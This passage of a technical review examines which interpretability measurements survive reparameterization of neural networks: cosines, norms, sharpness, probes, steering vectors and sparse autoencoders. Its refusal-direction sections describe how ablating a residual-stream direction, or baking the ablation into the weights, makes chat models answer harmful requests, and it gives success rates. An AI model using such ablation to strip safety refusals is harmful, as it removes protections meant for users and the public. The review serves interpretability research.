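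*Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) had already described this problem in simpler models such as word2vec, which learn one vector for each word and another for each context a word appears in. The training objective depends only on the products of word and context vectors, so multiplying the word vectors by any invertible matrix and the context vectors by its inverse leaves the objective unchanged. But this can change the cosines between word vectors, which the benchmarks use to compare words.

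For vectors with d entries, this leaves d(d+1)/2 − 1 independent ways to change the cosines without changing the training objective, or 45,149 when d is 300. Carrington and colleagues also pointed out that a common method of improving benchmark scores, multiplying the embedding by powers of its singular values, only moves the embedding to another member of its orbit. They concluded that much of the difference between two embeddings' scores may come from which members of their orbits the researchers happened to compare.

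Recommender systems have the same freedom. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied models that learn two matrices, A and B, with one row per item. The product A·Bᵀ determines how much a user's past choice of one item raises the score of another. Engineers often treat the rows of B as item vectors and use the cosines between them to find similar items.

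Suppose there are two items and A·Bᵀ has rows (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5). Someone who chose the first item gets a score of 0.5 for that item and 0.4 for the other. Apart from rounding, each pair of matrices below has this product:

| Rows of A | Rows of B | Cosine between the items |
|---|---|---|
| (0.67, 0.22) and (0.67, −0.22) | (0.67, 0.22) and (0.67, −0.22) | 0.80 |
| (0.64, 0.07) and (0.64, −0.07) | (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | 0 |
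| (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | (0.64, 0.07) and (0.64, −0.07) | 0.98 |

The recommendations are identical, but the items are unrelated by one measurement and almost the same by another. Steck and colleagues proved that this can happen with any number of items if the vectors have as many entries as there are items and training penalizes only large entries in the product A·Bᵀ. Under those conditions, one choice of A and B makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0.

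A training objective that penalizes the user vectors and the item vectors separately removes the ambiguity. Only rotations and reflections remain possible, and these don't change the cosines. Weight decay similarly reduces the freedom of an attention head's queries and keys. Steck and colleagues point out that even when the cosines are unique, they may not be the best measure of how similar the items are.

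They also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five clusters, with item vectors of 50 entries. Three reasonable rescalings of one trained model gave visibly different patterns of similarity, and the model with separate penalties gave a fourth. They compared the patterns only by eye, so the simulation illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how often the problem would mislead anyone.

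*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem comes from normalizing the vectors only after training. If training keeps every item vector at length 1, stretching the axes is no longer allowed, because it would change some of the lengths. Many systems that compare images or sentences already normalize their vectors during training.

The proof does not account for cases in which stretching one axis and squeezing another leaves the vectors' lengths unchanged. The item vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have length 1 and a cosine of 0. Multiplying their first coordinates by 1.34 and their second by 0.45 gives (0.95, 0.32) and (0.95, −0.32), which also have length 1 but a cosine of 0.8. Applying the inverse scaling to the matrix A keeps the recommendations the same.

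The conclusion is correct if there are enough items. A symmetric k × k matrix has k(k+1)/2 free entries, so that many sufficiently varied unit vectors are needed to rule out everything except rotations and reflections. For vectors with 50 entries, that is 1,275 items, somewhat more than in the simulation.

The two papers also disagree less than Bouhsine suggests. Steck and colleagues blamed the freedom in the learned vectors rather than cosine similarity itself, and they proposed training on cosine similarity as one remedy.

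### How far cosines move in a trained network

Cain measured the effect in his digit classifier and in a small convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 images with 68 percent accuracy. In both networks, he inserted the matrix D and its inverse before the final classifier, which left every prediction unchanged.

| Measurement | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute change in cosine | 0.13 | 0.05 |
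| Overlap between each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The overlap is the number of images on both lists of neighbours divided by the number on at least one list. Two lists of ten that share eight images have an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67, so 0.72 corresponds to about 8.4 shared images. This means that about 16 percent of the neighbours changed, rather than the roughly 28 percent that Cain infers.

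Cain then varied D's condition number, the ratio of its strongest stretch to its weakest. With a condition number of 1, D can only rotate, reflect and rescale uniformly, and the cosines didn't change. At 20, the cosines in the CIFAR-10 network changed by about 0.08 on average, and 37 percent of images had a different nearest neighbour.

However, these networks may no longer have the original architecture. Cain doesn't say which activation function the networks use. If the hidden layer ends in ReLU, as is common, the earlier weights generally can't absorb D, so the transformed network is the original with an extra linear layer.

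If so, a purist can't rely on these measurements. The qualitative conclusion still holds for ReLU, because stretching one unit can turn a cosine of 0.71 into 0.995. But the figures of 0.13 and 0.05 don't measure how much cosines would change under reordering and positive rescaling alone. That would require repeating the experiment with matrices that only stretch individual units.

The results apply even less to the residual stream of an RMSNorm transformer. Every reparameterization there has a condition number of 1, the one setting where Cain's experiment found no effect. Cain acknowledges that normalization and residual connections may limit the freedom to reparameterize larger models.

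### Angles between keys

Some explanations of how language models work use cosines at a reading point where they aren't invariant. One example comes from a method for saving memory. As a model processes text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. This store, the KV cache, grows with the length of the text, so a device with little memory has to discard part of it.

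*KeyDiff* (Park, Jones and colleagues, 2025) computes each key's average cosine similarity with the other keys in the same attention head, keeps the tokens with the lowest averages and discards the rest. It doesn't use attention scores. This helps when a device has to read a long prompt in blocks, because attention scores from the early blocks don't show which tokens later blocks will need.

On LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, using the method to limit the cache to about 8,000 tokens lowered the performance of two Llama models by no more than 0.04 percent compared with an unlimited cache. A limit of about 6,000 tokens lowered it by up to 1.5 percent.

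Park and colleagues explain this by observing that keys unlike the others tend to receive high attention scores, whatever the query. They illustrate the pattern with two attention heads of Llama 3.2 3B. They also prove a bound. Suppose a query has a cosine of β with one key and α with the average key, where β is positive and α is negative. Then the cosine between that key and the average key is at most

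1 + αβ − α²/2 − β²/2.

For example, if β is 0.5 and α is −0.5, the bound is 0.5, so a key that attracts this query must differ noticeably from the average key.

Yao and colleagues object that none of these cosines is invariant, because even with rotary encoding a reparameterization can stretch each pair of key coordinates by its own factor.

This can change which tokens KeyDiff keeps. For example, three keys might be zero everywhere except in two coordinates, which belong to different pairs and have the values (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 3). Their average cosines with the other two keys are 0.51, 0.80 and 0.61, so a cache with room for one token would keep the first, whose average is lowest. Multiplying the first pair by ten changes the values to (10, 0), (10, 1) and (10, 3) and the averages to 0.976, 0.988 and 0.970, so the cache would keep the third.

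The bound follows from geometry, so it holds in both versions of the head, but it may be informative in only one. Attention scores keep their signs, so α stays negative and β stays positive. But a reparameterization can usually bring both cosines as close to zero as desired by stretching one pair far more than another. The bound then approaches 1, where it excludes nothing.

Yao and colleagues also show how to ask the question in an invariant way. Two keys k₁ and k₂ are interchangeable for attention if swapping them hardly changes the scores. For a query q, the score changes by qᵀ(k₁ − k₂). Squaring this and averaging over the queries the model actually computes gives

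d² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀ·Ω·(k₁ − k₂),

where Ω is the average of q·qᵀ. If the keys differ by 2 in some coordinate and the query there is 3, the score changes by 6. After a tenfold stretch the keys differ by 20 and the query is 0.3, so the change is still 6. If the queries vary equally in all directions and the keys have equal lengths, d ranks pairs of keys in the same order as their cosines do.

They offer this distance as an illustration and don't test it in a cache. It might not improve on KeyDiff, since discarding a token also discards its value vector, and d doesn't depend on that vector.

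Yao and colleagues do not dispute that KeyDiff works, and a pragmatist can explain why it does. Weight decay pushes each pair of coordinates towards a particular balance between queries and keys, so independently trained models may have similar enough key geometry for the same rule to succeed. This explanation relies on training, whereas Park and colleagues explain KeyDiff's success by the geometry of the keys and queries. One could test how much KeyDiff depends on training by stretching the pairs of key coordinates in a Llama model, checking that its outputs are unchanged, and running KeyDiff again.

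### Lengths in the residual stream

Lengths are less robust than angles because uniform rescaling changes lengths but not angles. In a model with RMSNorm, every stream vector can be made three times as long with almost no effect on the output. The claim "the stream vector at layer 20 has length 40" therefore holds for one version of the model but not for its rescaled versions.

Rescaling doesn't change ratios of lengths. If a token's stream vector has length 10 at layer 5 and 40 at layer 20, the lengths in the rescaled model are 30 and 120, and the ratio is 4 in both models. The ratio between two tokens' lengths at the same layer is also unchanged, so "this token's vector is fifty times as long as a typical one" is an invariant claim.

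Researchers often report that the stream grows longer from layer to layer, and Yao and colleagues also mention this. The claim is invariant under the architecture's own reparameterizations if it is stated as a ratio, such as "it quadruples between layers 5 and 20". The shape of the growth is also invariant, because multiplying every length by the same factor can't turn steady growth into accelerating growth. "It grows by 2 units per layer" isn't invariant, since the unit is arbitrary. For the same reason, one can compare two models' growth ratios but not their raw lengths.

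In a LayerNorm model, the researcher should again subtract each vector's mean first. Otherwise, the stream could appear to grow along the all-ones direction, which no layer reads.

The stream's growth matters because each layer takes a normalized copy of the stream as input. If a layer adds a vector of length 2 at a right angle to the stream, it turns a stream vector of length 10 by about 11 degrees but one of length 40 by about 3 degrees. Mainly the turn affects later layers, so the ratio of the added vector's length to the stream's length is more informative than either length alone.

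At other reading points, rescaling can change even the ratio of two norms. Suppose two tokens have ReLU activations of (3, 0) and (0, 4), so the second vector is longer. Doubling the first unit's activations gives (6, 0) and (0, 4), and now the first vector is longer. Rescaling does preserve the ratio between a single unit's activations on two tokens.

### Steering strength

Ratios of lengths also give a better measure of how strongly a researcher steers a model than the added vector's length alone, which depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. An added vector of length 8 is a fifth as long as a stream vector of length 40. In a copy of the model rescaled by 3, the stream vector has length 120, and the same intervention requires a vector of length 24, which is still a fifth as long.

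Published methods use different conventions, and Yao and colleagues compare several. Activation Addition subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for another and multiplies the difference by a coefficient. The difference scales with the residual stream, so a coefficient of 2 has the same effect in a rescaled copy of the network. But the differences vary in length across pairs of prompts, so the same coefficient can produce a large change for one pair and a small change for another.

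Contrastive Activation Addition, which averages such differences over many examples, gives the vectors for different behaviours a common length at each layer but doesn't equalize lengths across layers. This makes coefficients easier to compare between behaviours than between layers. The coefficient also depends on the model's arbitrary scale if the common length is a fixed number such as 1, but not if it is the average length of the vectors themselves.

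Inference-Time Intervention takes a third approach and measures the added vector in standard deviations of the activations along its direction. Rotating or uniformly rescaling the activations doesn't affect that number. Researchers who use any of these methods on the residual stream could make their results easier to compare by also reporting the added vector's norm as a fraction of the stream's norm at that layer.

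### The dispute over flat minima

Machine learning researchers have already had a dispute over a popular measurement that isn't invariant, the flatness of a minimum of the loss. A minimum is flat if small changes to the network's weights raise the loss only a little, and sharp if they raise it a lot. Networks at flat minima had tended to perform better on new data, and some researchers thought flatness explained why.

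Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, answered that one can make a minimum sharper without changing the function. For example, in the one-neuron network, let the input and desired output be 1 and the loss be half the squared error. Every setting with a·b = 1 is then a minimum, and the greatest curvature of the loss at each minimum is a² + b².

| Weights | Greatest curvature | Largest loss within a distance of 0.1 |
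|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.011 |
| (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 0.5 |

Dinh and colleagues proved similar results for ReLU networks, where positive rescaling plays the same role. Rescaling can make the greatest curvature arbitrarily large, and in deep networks it can make many directions sharp at once. Another definition measures flatness by the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss stays low. That volume is infinite for every minimum they considered, so it can't distinguish good minima from bad ones. They found no such problem within the ReLU architecture for a definition that uses the loss only along randomly chosen directions.

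They also separately discussed changes of variables, which record the same weight setting in different units rather than moving to a different setting. If the loss is (w − 1)²/2, its curvature at the minimum is 1. Writing w as 10·v raises the curvature with respect to v to 100, although the network has not changed. Machine-learning papers often call this a reparameterization too.

Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) replied to this second point in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*. Curvature measures how fast the loss rises per unit of distance, so it depends on a metric, an inner product that gives lengths to changes in the weights. People leave out the ordinary metric because it is so familiar, then forget to convert it when they change variables.

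Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and G the matrix of the metric. Kristiadi and colleagues measure sharpness by the eigenvalues of G⁻¹·H. In the example, changing the parameter from w to v raises H from 1 to 100. A step of 0.1 in v is a step of 1 in w, so G must also rise from 1 to 100 to keep lengths the same. The sharpness is therefore 1 in both parameterizations.

They leave the rescaling of ReLU networks to future work, and converting the metric doesn't by itself solve that problem. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are different points in the same weight space, and with the ordinary metric at both points, their sharpness is still 2 and 100.01. Making these values equal requires a metric that is invariant under the rescaling, such as one that measures relative changes in a and b. A 1 percent change in a then has the same length at every point of the orbit, and the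 sharpness is 2 throughout.

The reply also has a drawback. Invariance can't determine which metric to use, because any metric gives an invariant result if one converts it correctly. Yet the choice of metric can reverse a comparison. Suppose the loss at one minimum has curvatures of 1 and 4 along two weight axes, and at another it has curvatures of 4 and 2. The curvatures total 5 at the first minimum and 6 at the second, so the second is sharper by that measure. If the metric counts steps along the first axis as twice as long, the curvatures along that axis fall to a quarter. The totals become 4.25 and 3, and the first minimum is sharper.

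Angles between activations also depend on the choice of inner product. One can make any angle invariant by specifying an inner product uᵀ·G·v and converting G whenever the coordinates change, but the choice of G needs a separate justification.

Kristiadi and colleagues suggest taking the metric from the optimizer. They use the ordinary metric for SGD and one based on the sizes of past gradients for Adam, and find that Adam reaches much sharper minima. This result doesn't depend on the choice of variables, but it does depend on using a different metric for each network. Adam's metric may account for part of the difference, since measuring sharpness with it involves dividing by gradient sizes, which are usually small near a minimum, and this makes the measured sharpness larger.

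*Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) gives a different, pragmatic reply to Dinh and colleagues. It accepts that one can construct sharp minima that generalize well, but argues that sharpness and test error are strongly correlated in the networks that training produces. It cites a large 2019 comparison in which measures of sharpness were the best of more than 40 candidates at predicting generalization, as well as training methods that seek flat minima and improve accuracy.

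This is good evidence that sharpness is a useful indicator when networks come from similar training procedures. Dinh and colleagues did not deny the correlation, only that flatness, as usually defined, could explain generalization, since a rescaled network generalizes just as well. The success of methods that seek flat minima doesn't settle whether flatness explains generalization, because those methods also change which function the network learns.

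The problem still affects current methods. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, 2026) examines a way of estimating how uncertain a trained network's predictions are from the curvature of the loss and a number, chosen from the training data, for how strongly to expect small weights. In a ReLU version of the one-neuron network, with a single training input of 1 and a noise variance of 1, the paper's formula sets this number to 0.41 for the weights (1, 1) and 0.01 for (10, 0.1). The estimated variance of the same prediction is then 0.83 with the first weights and 1.00 with the second.

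Pal and Rai solve this by first moving every network to a standard member of its orbit, with a fixed balance between each unit's incoming and outgoing weights. All rescaled copies then give the same estimate. But they still have to choose the balance, which they do by how well the resulting model accounts for the training data.

Researchers can therefore make sharpness well defined by choosing a suitable metric or a standard member of each orbit. Doing so does not show that sharpness explains generalization. A convincing test would fix the metric before looking at the results, then check whether sharpness still predicts test error across networks trained with different optimizers and architectures.

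## Claims about feature directions

A direction for refusal or truthfulness can be a displacement (a vector that researchers add to an activation) or a readout (the coefficients that a linear probe learns). Both are lists of d numbers, but reparameterizing the network changes them by different rules.

If a reparameterization multiplies every activation by an invertible matrix A, a displacement v becomes A·v and a readout w becomes A⁻ᵀ·w, where A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A.

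### When a probe and a steering vector coincide

Let A have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so A⁻ᵀ has rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1). Suppose a researcher trains a probe and separately finds a steering vector, and both equal (2, 1).

| | Original network | Rewritten network |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Probe | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Angle between them | 0° | 45° |
| Rise in the probe's output when the vector is added | 5 | 5 |

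The steering vector has the same effect on the probe in both networks, but the probe and steering directions are the same only in the original network.

Converting every readout into a displacement can't repair this, because the only conversion rule that respects all invertible maps always returns zero. Yao and colleagues prove this for two or more dimensions. In two dimensions, take the readout (1, 0), which returns the first coordinate, and suppose the rule converts it to (p, q). Adding the first coordinate to the second doesn't change this readout, so it can't change (p, q) either. But it turns (p, q) into (p, p + q), so p must be 0. Doubling the second coordinate doesn't change the readout either, so q must also be 0. For any other nonzero readout, some invertible map turns (1, 0) into it, so the rule returns zero for that readout too.

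An inner product of the form uᵀ·G·v converts a displacement v to the readout G·v. In the original network, G is the identity matrix, so the displacement (2, 1) converts to the readout (2, 1). After the change, G becomes A⁻ᵀ·G·A⁻¹, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), which converts the displacement (3, 1) to (2, −1), the correct readout in the new coordinates.

Common claims about directions differ in how much of this they need:

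| Claim | Requirement |
|---|---|
| "Adding this vector makes the model refuse" | None; true after any invertible map if the vector changes to match |
| "A linear probe can read this property" | None; true after any invertible map if the probe changes to match |
| "These two steering vectors are parallel" | None |
| "The probe points the same way as the steering vector" | An inner product, though its overall scale doesn't matter |
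| "These two features are nearly orthogonal" | An inner product, though its overall scale doesn't matter |
| "The probe's coefficients can serve as the steering vector" | An inner product with a fixed scale |

A probe can also depend on the network's parameterization because of how it is fitted. Many researchers penalize the sum of the squared coefficients. Stretching a coordinate tenfold divides the coefficient required for the same output by ten, and its contribution to the penalty by a hundred. A probe trained on the rewritten network may therefore differ from the transformed version of the original probe.

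In the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, the architecture determines an inner product up to scale. For a rotation or reflection A, A⁻ᵀ equals A, so displacements and readouts transform the same way. But rescaling all coordinates by the same factor changes their lengths in opposite directions. If the stream is multiplied by 10, a steering vector (2, 1) becomes (20, 10) and a probe (2, 1) becomes (0.2, 0.1). Steering with the probe's coefficients would then add a vector 100 times too short.

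### What a readout says about where a feature lies

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) rely on this conversion in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* without stating it. They note that transformers pass information through linear maps such as the unembedding, and argue that any feature read through such a map must occupy a fixed subspace. Their proof starts from a readout w and concludes that the relevant information lies in a subspace determined by w.

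Without an inner product, a readout determines only which activations give the same value. The readout (1, 0) gives 5 for (5, 2), (5, 4) and every other activation that starts with 5. Adding (1, 0), (1, 3) or any other vector that starts with 1 raises the value to 6. Under the dot product, (1, 0) is the shortest of these vectors.

One of their experiments doesn't need that step. They trained small transformers on division modulo 97 with a nonlinear output layer in place of the unembedding. The networks reached about 95 percent accuracy, but a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20 percent. In other runs, the network arranged its embeddings in a circle and the probe succeeded. This is some evidence that linear output layers make information linearly readable, a claim that holds under every invertible map.

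Saurez and colleagues also claim that a word's own hidden state gives the direction of its concept, so that the state for "France" gives the direction that represents France in a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. They compared cosine similarities in individual attention heads of Llama 3 8B. On four sets of concepts, 86.0 to 97.6 percent of heads had higher similarity within a concept than between concepts. If they took these vectors before the head's output matrix, some of the comparisons could come out differently in an equivalent model, because the architecture allows any invertible map there.

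### The refusal direction

The best-known single direction in a language model is the refusal direction that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the residual stream over 128 harmful instructions and subtracted its average over 128 harmless ones, at every layer and at each token that the chat format places after the instruction. They then used separate validation prompts to select the one difference r that best controlled refusal with the least effect on other behaviour.

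They first used r to induce refusal, adding it to the stream at the layer it came from, at every token. Models that normally answer harmless requests began to refuse them. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful."

To prevent refusal, they removed the component along r at every layer and token. If r̂ is r divided by its length, this replaces each activation x with

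x − r̂·(r̂ᵀ·x).

Removing the direction r from the residual stream made models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refuse less often and produce unsafe answers. The same operation can be built into the weights that write to the stream. On a separate set of 159 requests, that version succeeded 79.2 percent of the time with Qwen 7B. With Llama-2 7B, it succeeded 22.6 percent of the time with the model's default system prompt and 79.9 percent without one, so the size of the effect depends on the context as well as on r.

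All of these models use RMSNorm. Rotating the stream rotates r and the result of adding or removing r in the same way. Both findings therefore hold under the rotations that the architecture allows, and by that standard they describe the network rather than one parameterization of it.

Researchers still use this method. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, computes a difference of average activations at each layer of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers add this vector, project it out, and measure its cosine with each question's activation. Taking the cosine uses the vector as a readout, although they computed it as a displacement.

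### Whether one estimate serves as two objects

Yao and colleagues object that Arditi's team treated one estimate, r, as two kinds of mathematical object. The length of r mattered when the team added it, so r was a displacement in that experiment. Before removing r, the team divided it by its length, so only the line through r mattered. The critics conclude that the two experiments concern different mathematical spaces and that neither is enough to show that there is one refusal direction.

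This part of the criticism is weak. Every nonzero vector r determines a line, and any invertible linear map A sends that line to the line through A·r. The critics' own scheme allows comparisons between different spaces when such a map connects them. Going from the line back to the vector would be a problem, because the line doesn't determine the vector's length, but nobody did that here.

Their account of ablation also leaves out how much to remove from each activation. The line determines only what to remove. The factor r̂ᵀ·x gives the amount, using r̂ as a readout. Ablation therefore uses the vector as both a displacement and a readout, and it relies on the dot product to turn one into the other.

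Suppose r is (1, 0) and the activation is (5, 2). Ablating r gives (0, 2). The matrix A from before leaves r at (1, 0), turns the activation into (7, 2), and turns the ablated activation into (2, 2), which is the correct result in the rewritten network. But a researcher who applies the ablation formula directly to (7, 2) gets (0, 2). Both calculations use the same line, so the line alone can't determine the result. To get (2, 2), the researcher has to measure how much of r to subtract with the transformed readout (1, −1), which gives 5 instead of 7.

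A more general formula keeps the two roles apart:

x − r·(wᵀ·x)/(wᵀ·r).

Ablating a feature direction r subtracts a multiple of r from the activation, and a linear readout w sets the multiple. This operation is covariant under every invertible linear map, provided r and w are transformed along with the activations. Orthogonal ablation sets w equal to r, which requires an inner product because directions and readouts transform differently. The claim "adding r causes refusal" survives any invertible linear map, but "projecting out r prevents refusal" depends on the inner product, though not on its scale.

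In the residual streams that Arditi and colleagues studied, the permitted reparameterizations preserve the dot product, so their result stands. But the dot product may not be the right way to measure how much refusal an activation contains. One could test this by ablating r with a trained refusal probe as w, then comparing the effects on refusal and other abilities with those of the original ablation. If they were similar, the conclusion would depend less on the choice of inner product.

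### Refusal cones

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for refusal directions using gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They started with a random vector and adjusted it until it met three goals. Removing it had to make the model answer harmful requests, adding it had to make the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it had to leave answers to harmless requests unchanged.

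Removing the resulting vectors worked about as well as removing the difference of averages, and subtracting them worked better on average. They also caused less damage. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Gemma 2 2B scored 55.8 without any intervention, 47.8 with the difference of averages removed, and 51.4 with the optimized vector removed.

They then searched for sets of such vectors, optimizing several at right angles to one another so that every combination with nonnegative coefficients would also control refusal. These combinations form a cone. The researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone and found working cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The least effective directions got worse as the dimension rose, especially in smaller models, and in Gemma 2 2B performance fell markedly beyond four dimensions.

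This finding depends on the right angles. If one vector controls refusal, vectors very close to it should too, so a very narrow cone with as many dimensions as the residual stream probably always exists. Wollschläger and colleagues found that some of the cones are wide. Measuring width requires an inner product. The vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) are about 11 degrees apart, but stretching the second axis tenfold puts them at a right angle. RMSNorm doesn't allow that stretch in the residual stream, so the finding is invariant where they made it. At a reading point that allows every invertible map, a count of dimensions obtained this way would mean little.

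They also found that directions can be orthogonal without being independent. They optimized a refusal vector to be orthogonal to the difference of averages. Removing either vector from the activations reduced the cosine between the activations and the other vector in later layers. An inner product only relates vectors at a single point in the network, and a later layer can read one direction and write to another, whatever the angle between them.

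They therefore called two directions representationally independent if removing one leaves the other's cosine with the activations unchanged at every layer, and they searched for refusal directions that came close to this. They found several, each less effective than the one before. Removing several together worked better than removing one, and in Gemma 2 2B four or more outperformed the difference of averages. Their definition still relies on cosines and orthogonal ablation, so it also requires an inner product.

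One direction is enough to control refusal, as Arditi's interventions showed, but this work found others that can too, which undermines the word "single" in Arditi's title. Wollschläger and colleagues optimized all their directions toward the same target answers, and they can't rule out other regions that also control refusal.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar view after sorting refusals into 11 categories, such as safety refusals and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The difference-of-averages vectors for these categories have distinct directions, as measured by cosine. Yet steering along any of them produces nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Ablation has less uniform effects and leaves some components of refusal in place. Two vectors can thus have similar effects even when the angle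 between them is large. Comparing their effects is a better way to tell whether they serve the same function, and it doesn't require an inner product.

A vector computed from averages over harmful and harmless prompts can mix harmfulness with refusal, since the harmful prompts are usually also the ones a model refuses. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, describes experiments from 2025 that extracted one direction for harmfulness from the instruction itself and another for refusal from the tokens after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

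### Inference-time intervention

The choice between displacement and readout matters more inside attention heads, where the architecture supplies no inner product. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of that name, which shifts the activations of selected heads to make a model's answers more truthful.

They paired TruthfulQA's 817 questions with true and false answers, giving 5,918 question-answer pairs. For every head in LLaMA-7B, they trained a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3 percent. They kept the heads with the most accurate probes and, for every token the model generated, added the vector α·σ·θ to the activation of each of these heads. Here θ is a unit vector, σ is the standard deviation of the activations along it, and α sets the strength. In Alpaca, a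 version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, this raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5 to 65.1 percent.

Li and colleagues compared three choices of θ: the probe's coefficients (a readout), the difference between the average true and false activations (a displacement), and a direction from a method that needs less labelling. They note that following the coefficients amounts to one gradient step toward a higher probability of "true" from the probe. A gradient step increases the probe's output as fast as possible per unit of distance, which again requires a way to measure distance.

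Yao and colleagues audited this method and found it partly consistent. The added vector changes as a displacement should under rotation and uniform rescaling, because σ sets the step's length, but using a probe as a displacement still depends on the chosen geometry.

The audit doesn't apply its own rule about reading points. It intervenes after the head has averaged its values and before the output matrix, where the architecture allows any invertible linear change of basis, the group GL(d_head). Rotations and uniform rescaling are only a small part of that group, so passing a test for them doesn't establish invariance under the whole group.

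Suppose a head has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 1 and 4, and the difference between the true and false averages is (1, 1). With equally many true and false answers, a least-squares probe is proportional to (1, 0.25), because it divides each entry of the difference by that coordinate's variance. The two candidate directions, the difference and the probe, are 31 degrees apart. Halving the second coordinate and doubling the matching weights in the output matrix leaves the network's function unchanged.

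| | Original head | Rewritten head |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | (1, 1) | (1, 0.5) |
| Probe | (1, 0.25) | (1, 0.5) |
| Step along the difference, with α = 1 | (1.12, 1.12) | (0.89, 0.45) |

In the rewritten head, the probe and the difference of averages point in the same direction. Steering with the probe is no longer the same intervention, because the original probe direction, (1, 0.25), corresponds to (1, 0.125) after the change, but the new probe direction is (1, 0.5). Steering with the difference of averages keeps the same direction, but the step is too short. The original step becomes (1.12, 0.56) in the new coordinates, and the step in the rewritten head is only 80 percent as long.

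One can avoid both problems by steering along the difference of averages and using the probe only to set the length of the step, so that the probe's output rises by α standard deviations. In the example, the step is then (0.89, 0.89) in the original head and (0.89, 0.45) in the rewritten one, and these are the same intervention.

A pragmatist could answer that weight decay supplies the missing inner product by balancing a head's value and output matrices. If LLaMA's heads are close to balanced, the ordinary dot product within them is a reproducible choice. That would make it reasonable to compare a probe with a steering vector, but it wouldn't show that the probe is the better vector to add.

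### The symmetries of sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder gives each feature both a readout, which is a row of the encoder matrix, and a displacement, which is a learned vector in the decoder. The encoder multiplies an activation x by its matrix, adds a bias and applies a function such as ReLU. This produces one latent for each candidate feature, and most latents are zero for any given x. The decoder reconstructs x by multiplying each latent by its displacement vector and adding up the results and a bias.

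Multiplying the activations by an invertible matrix A leaves every latent's value unchanged if the decoder's vectors are also multiplied by A and the encoder's rows by A⁻ᵀ. A trained autoencoder can therefore be converted to fit any network rewritten this way. An autoencoder newly trained on the rewritten network may not match the converted one, because training minimizes a loss that depends on the coordinates. That loss is usually the squared length of the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many latents.

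As Yao and colleagues point out, the reconstruction error restricts A. The error e becomes A·e, and its length stays the same for every e only if A is a rotation or reflection. If A stretches the first coordinate tenfold, errors in that coordinate count a hundred times as much, and training will devote more latents to it. This isn't a problem in the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, because the architecture already rules out such stretching. For an autoencoder trained on a head's values, the learned features may depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Uniform rescaling matters slightly even in the residual stream, because it changes the balance between the error and the penalty unless the researcher adjusts the penalty's strength.

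The latents have symmetries of their own. If any invertible matrix could mix them and the decoder could undo the mixing, individual latents would have no meaning. Yao and colleagues say the sparsity penalty leaves only reordering and sign flips. But in a ReLU autoencoder, the ReLU already prevents mixing and sign flips, as it does in a feed-forward layer, so the penalty affects only rescaling.

A common sparsity penalty for sparse autoencoders is the sum of the latents. Suppose a latent has the value 4 and its decoder vector is (1, 0). Changing these to 0.004 and (1000, 0) gives the same reconstruction and cuts that latent's contribution to the penalty by a factor of a thousand, although the representation is no sparser. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) describes this loophole and the usual remedy, fixing the length of every decoder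 vector at 1.

| Part of the autoencoder | What it rules out | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Squared reconstruction error | Uneven stretching of the activations | Rotations, reflections and shifts of the activations |
| ReLU | Mixing latents and flipping their signs | Reordering latents and rescaling each by a positive factor |
| Sum of latents as penalty, with decoder vectors of length 1 | Rescaling latents | Reordering latents |
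| TopK, which keeps only the k largest latents | Rescaling latents by different factors | Reordering latents and rescaling all of them together |

Another design, JumpReLU, sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, and its penalty counts the active latents. Rescaling a latent together with its threshold changes neither the reconstruction nor the count, so this design needs some other convention to fix the scale.

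### Whether the learned features are canonical

Removing these symmetries doesn't guarantee that training finds one natural list of features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). They tested this by varying the number of latents across eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, which had between 768 and 98,304 latents, and across two trained on Gemma 2 2B.

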